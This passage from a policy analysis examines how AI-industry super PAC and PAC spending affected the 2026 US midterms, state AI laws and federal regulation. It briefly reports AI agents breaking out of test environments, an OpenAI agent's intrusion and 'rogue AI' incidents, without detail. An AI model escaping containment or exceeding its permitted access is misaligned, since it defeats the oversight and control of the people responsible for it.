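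In July, Axios wrote that candidates were "not definitively winning or losing on the AI issue alone." The November results are largely consistent with that. Opposition to data centers became a significant factor in the fall, but even in South Carolina, where it was most closely tied to AI money, a large national swing and a newly appointed senator's weaknesses also contributed to the result.

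## Did the spending change how politicians treat AI?

Politicians took AI more seriously at the end of 2026 than at the start, but campaign money explains little of the change. In several states where the AI groups spent heavily, lawmakers passed new AI laws anyway. Leading the Future's attack on Alex Bores probably did draw attention to AI regulation, though unintentionally.

Political spending can affect policy without deciding who wins a seat. A donation may get the donor a meeting. If so, lawmakers who took AI money should have met the donors more often, and perhaps moved toward their views. An attack on one politician may frighten others. If so, lawmakers should have dropped or weakened AI bills after the networks began spending in their states. An expensive campaign may put a subject on the agenda whoever wins. If so, politicians should have talked about AI more than outside events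 alone would explain.

### What a small gift can buy

The best evidence on access comes from *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016), which reports an experiment run with a political organization. The organization asked 191 congressional offices for meetings with some of its members. All the proposed attendees lived in the district and had given to political campaigns. The organization told a random group of offices that these people were donors, and told the rest only that the attendees were constituents.

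Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew they would be meeting donors. The gap was wider for the most senior people. 12.5% of offices offered donors a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff, compared with 2.4% for constituents. Because the groups were assigned at random, the difference must be due to either the mention of donations or chance.

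The difference could be due to chance, since those percentages amount to about three offices in one group and eight in the other. The experiment also covered only one organization and one bill. It measured meetings rather than votes, and a chief of staff may meet with a donor without changing anything as a result.

The finding applies only loosely to AnthroPAC, which gave its 81 candidates an average of about $2,400. The people in the experiment were strangers to the offices they contacted, so staff knew almost nothing about them except that they were donors. Anthropic builds some of the most capable AI models in the world, and a committee writing an AI bill would probably take its call without a donation. The company also pays lobbyists to make such calls. It spent $1.56 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, more than four times the figure a year earlier, according to an analysis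 by the watchdog group Issue One cited by Michigan Public. That is nearly eight times what AnthroPAC gave to all its candidates by mid-October. A donation may still help a little, for example by getting a lobbyist into a fundraiser where a busy member has time to talk.

Nobody has published a record of which lawmakers met which AI donors, so a direct test is impossible. The recipients' later conduct is also weak evidence. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, was among AnthroPAC's recipients. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that he said in October that he supports a "kill switch" for AI models that go rogue. But AI agents had broken out of their test environments that summer, which would be enough reason for a committee chair to support one regardless of donations.

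Super PAC support is much larger, and Campaign Legal Center argues that it can determine whether a new officeholder backs a bill that the donors oppose. The clearest AI case is evidence against this. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) points out that Leading the Future spent $200,000 in the fall supporting Representative Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. The network may have hoped that he would listen to it on other bills, but it evidently did not require him to agree with it on this one.

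AI executives' unpopularity also limits what they can achieve by meeting with lawmakers. By late October, lawmakers had come to see the executives as a political liability, according to *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026).

### Did lawmakers back down?

Molly White told Michigan Public before the New York primary that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law. She thought the super PACs mainly wanted to send a message to other candidates, and that the winning side would use its victories "as sort of a threat". Bores lost, which gave Leading the Future a victory it could use that way. The table shows what happened to AI legislation in four states where the industry spent money.

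| State | What the AI groups did | What state officials did afterward |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Leading the Future named Bores its first target in November 2025 | Governor Hochul signed a weaker version of the RAISE Act in December |
| Florida | Leading the Future pledged about $5 million to Byron Donalds in February 2026 | The House speaker blocked the AI Bill of Rights; Donalds later promised to revisit it |
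| Illinois | Leading the Future and a Meta committee spent on the March primaries | The governor signed a frontier safety law in July |
| California | A Meta and Google committee spent $17 million on legislative races during the year | The state added two frontier AI laws in September |

New York best fits the explanation that politicians feared the spending. The legislature passed the tougher bill before Leading the Future existed, and the governor weakened it a few weeks after the network targeted the bill's sponsor. But New York governors often negotiate changes of this kind. In Florida, the Republican speaker had reason to care more about President Trump's opinion than about a super PAC's.

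Illinois and California are harder to reconcile with widespread fear. In June, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after Trump had warned them not to. In Utah, Doug Fiefia made the AI super PACs a theme of his campaign and won. Colorado did retreat, but under pressure from a lawsuit by xAI and the Justice Department rather than from campaign spending.

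In Congress, the most important change of position was Lori Trahan's. Jay Obernolte had looked for months for a Democrat willing to sponsor a bill that would override state AI laws, and in June she agreed. LawAI reported that Trahan attributed her decision to Anthropic's announcement of what its Mythos model could do in cybersecurity. That may not be her real reason, and the timing might suggest that the industry's money influenced her, but her explanation is plausible, and her bill did put binding duties on the largest developers.

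Micah Lasher, who saw the attack on Bores up close, endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies after winning the primary. But his seat was very safe, and the industry had never targeted him. A legislator in a more competitive district might have reacted differently to the attack.

All of these cases involve bills that legislators introduced. A legislator who was too afraid to write an AI bill would not be among them, so fear may have had more effect than the public record shows. But the record does rule out a general retreat like the one the crypto industry seemed to produce after 2024.

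### Did the attacks raise the issue?

Bores believes the spending did change how politicians treat AI. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) quotes him telling The Intercept that it "really served to elevate the issue of AI." He has an obvious interest in this view, since it gives an expensive defeat some purpose. The fight did make Bores better known, but that doesn't show that politicians treat AI differently.

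Most of the ads did not mention AI, so they cannot have done much for the issue directly. The effect would have come through news coverage and the opponents Leading the Future provoked. Guardrails Alliance, which exists to oppose the network, is the best example. In the fall it ran ads about candidates' positions on AI in Arizona, Montana, North Carolina and California. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) described this as a new kind of AI spending, meant to make the policy itself a campaign issue. Those ads would probably not have existed without Leading the Future's spending.

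It is uncertain how much the spending changed politicians' treatment of AI, because so much else happened in the same months, including the OpenAI agent's intrusion in July and local fights over data centers. The Senate talks on mandatory safety rules followed an Anthropic researcher's resignation in September, not the New York primary.

By November, AI had become an election issue. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centers weighed heavily in their choice. The question combined the two, so it cannot show how many voters were thinking about safety laws. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) judged that AI had not decided people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The fight over Bores probably brought AI regulation to politicians' notice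 somewhat earlier than events would have anyway.

### What the donors concluded

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Politico in early October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. This is the best-known verdict from inside the industry, but OpenAI itself had given nothing, so Altman was not judging his company's own donations. He also had a reason to say it, because the Brockmans' gift to Leading the Future had angered his staff.

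Some existing donors had second thoughts too. Greg Brockman had already backed out of a second gift. Hashim and Irwin report that Jay Carney, who works for Ron Conway, said Conway regretted ever giving money to the network. They also found that Leading the Future had received no new donations between July and September, when a super PAC would normally be raising money for the final weeks. Building the Future, the network's new committee supporting data centers, reported none either.

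That is still short of an exodus of donors. Conway was a small donor. Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their firm supplied most of the money, and none of them is known to have expressed regret. The network also had plenty of unspent money, so it didn't urgently need more from them. Its future depends mostly on Andreessen and Horowitz.

Hashim and Irwin blame the network's trouble on a bad forecast. They say it committed itself to positions, such as preemption without an equivalent federal standard, that became untenable after incidents involving rogue AI. They also think it repeated a mistake of the crypto industry's Fairshake by courting donors from both parties and then alienating some of them with partisan moves. The first explanation is convincing, but Transformer, where they write, says its own reporting helped stir up the backlash among OpenAI's staff, so it is not a detached observer.

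Donors on the other side drew the opposite conclusion about money. Guardrails Alliance reported $1.65 million in new donations in mid-October, while Leading the Future reported none.

### Federal AI policy after November 3

Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats when the new Congress meets in January, but Republicans control both chambers until then. In October, some Democrats feared that Republicans would use the lame-duck session to push through their preferred AI bill, perhaps the one John Thune and Amy Klobuchar had been negotiating or Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act. That had not happened by December 2. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, found no new laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks since Anthropic's Dario Amodei first called for a slowdown. Rijo (2026), in *Democrats win Congress*, concluded that the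 election result had upended Republican plans for preemption.

The administration can still act against state AI laws without Congress, but opponents continue to resist. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal preemption move since December 2025, and in late November 2026 it argued that no president or agency can erase a state AI law (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

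The annual defense bill shows how far the agenda had moved. In December 2025, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise conceded that the bill was not the "best place" for preemption, according to Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*. A year later, members of both parties wanted to use the defense bill to tighten chip export controls, which Anthropic and Public First both support. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released records on November 19 showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 advanced chips for Chinese buyers.

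News from the previous three weeks explains the push for tighter chip controls better than AnthroPAC's contribution to Mast does. Reporters had revealed close ties between Nvidia's chief executive and a former executive of a major customer. US officials suspected the former executive of working for Chinese intelligence, and the customer already faced allegations of helping to supply restricted chips to China. That scandal would have led to a push for tighter controls regardless of who had paid for campaign ads.

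### Amodei's plan and the White House

The White House continued to rely on voluntary commitments, chiefly the accord that AI companies signed there on September 29. Amodei argued on November 30 that this was not enough, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." He proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, outside evaluators working inside the labs, and government authority to block the training or release of a model. He also wanted companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.

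*AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) notes that Anthropic adopted its own waiting period, but of only 14 days. The shorter wait is understandable, because a company that waited three months alone would fall behind competitors that did not, and that is also the argument for requiring the wait by law.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture" and said its requirements were "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. But Amodei addressed his principles to frontier companies, and a threshold like the one in New York's law would exempt a firm that adapts a small model for its own use. Sacks's objection would be stronger if Congress also covered smaller models, as some safety advocates want because anyone can download such models and remove their safeguards.

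On the same day, Altman and Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans. This was very different from the aims of the network Brockman had funded. The midterm results cannot have started this change, because Altman had already endorsed Amodei's first appeal in September.

### What the new majorities want

Democrats agree on investigations more than on legislation. On election night Senator Ed Markey joked that Congress would have to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas". Incoming committee chairs have promised inquiries into AI companies, data centers, chip sales and the industry's ties to the White House.

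Congressional leaders have not settled who will write an AI bill. Hakeem Jeffries, who is likely to become speaker, would not rule out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee chairs lobbied against the idea to protect their committees' authority. In the Senate, Chuck Schumer won re-election as Democratic leader on December 1 against Chris Van Hollen, who had supported a joint committee. Lau and colleagues report that Schumer has not taken a position.

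Democrats are also divided over what a bill should contain. "There is no plan," a party insider told Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026). "It's just various tribes warring in the dark." *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* describes progressives who want moratoriums and protection for workers, and business-friendly members who prefer milder versions of both. Others would begin with disclosure rules that states already have, or with independent audits of frontier models.

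Hashim still expected a law stronger than the FRONTIER Act in the first months of 2027, with mandatory testing and narrower preemption. With 56 senators, Democrats would need only four Republicans to reach 60 votes. Trump is the larger obstacle, because overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, and Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican House members to get there. Hashim thinks the defeat might persuade Trump to sign, but this is the weakest part of the forecast, because Trump would have to accept the kind of regulation he has resisted all year.

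States may act on AI before the federal government does. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) predicts that the patchwork of state laws will survive.

Very little of this follows from the AI groups' spending. The new majorities came from a national swing that defeated candidates backed by both networks. The groups may have contributed indirectly, since Hashim argues that members of Congress will fear the industry's super PACs less after their poor results in November. If so, the spending's clearest effect on policy came through Leading the Future's losses, without which Congress might have been more cautious.

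### Plans for 2028

Few of the people involved seem to think they should stop spending. In October, Anthropic began hiring for a program aimed at the next presidential race, according to *Anthropic launching 'presidential engagement' effort ahead of 2028 election* (Forlini, 2026). The person in charge will study the likely candidates in both parties, offer them and their advisers briefings on AI policy "on equal terms", and prepare Anthropic's executives to meet them. The plans also cover the party conventions and the transition to a new administration. The same team will run the company's political funding.

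Bruce Freed, who leads the Center for Political Accountability, told Forlini that he had never seen a company engage with presidential campaigns so formally. He saw it as an attempt at "shaping or staving off government regulation or oversight." Anthropic is more likely to be trying to shape regulation than to stave it off, since it has asked for stricter rules than Congress has been willing to pass. Freed's concern applies whichever rules the company wants, because a candidate with no AI policy could end up learning the subject mainly from a company that the policy would govern.

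AnthroPAC will be a small part of this, even with its higher contribution limit. Leading the Future still has money to spend, and Hashim expects it to return with a much more partisan plan. Innovation Council Action, the pro-Trump group that Sacks backs, may already have one. Irwin and colleagues report that its directors include executives from Sacks's venture capital firm and an apparent political consultant who oversees Vice President JD Vance's donor relations.
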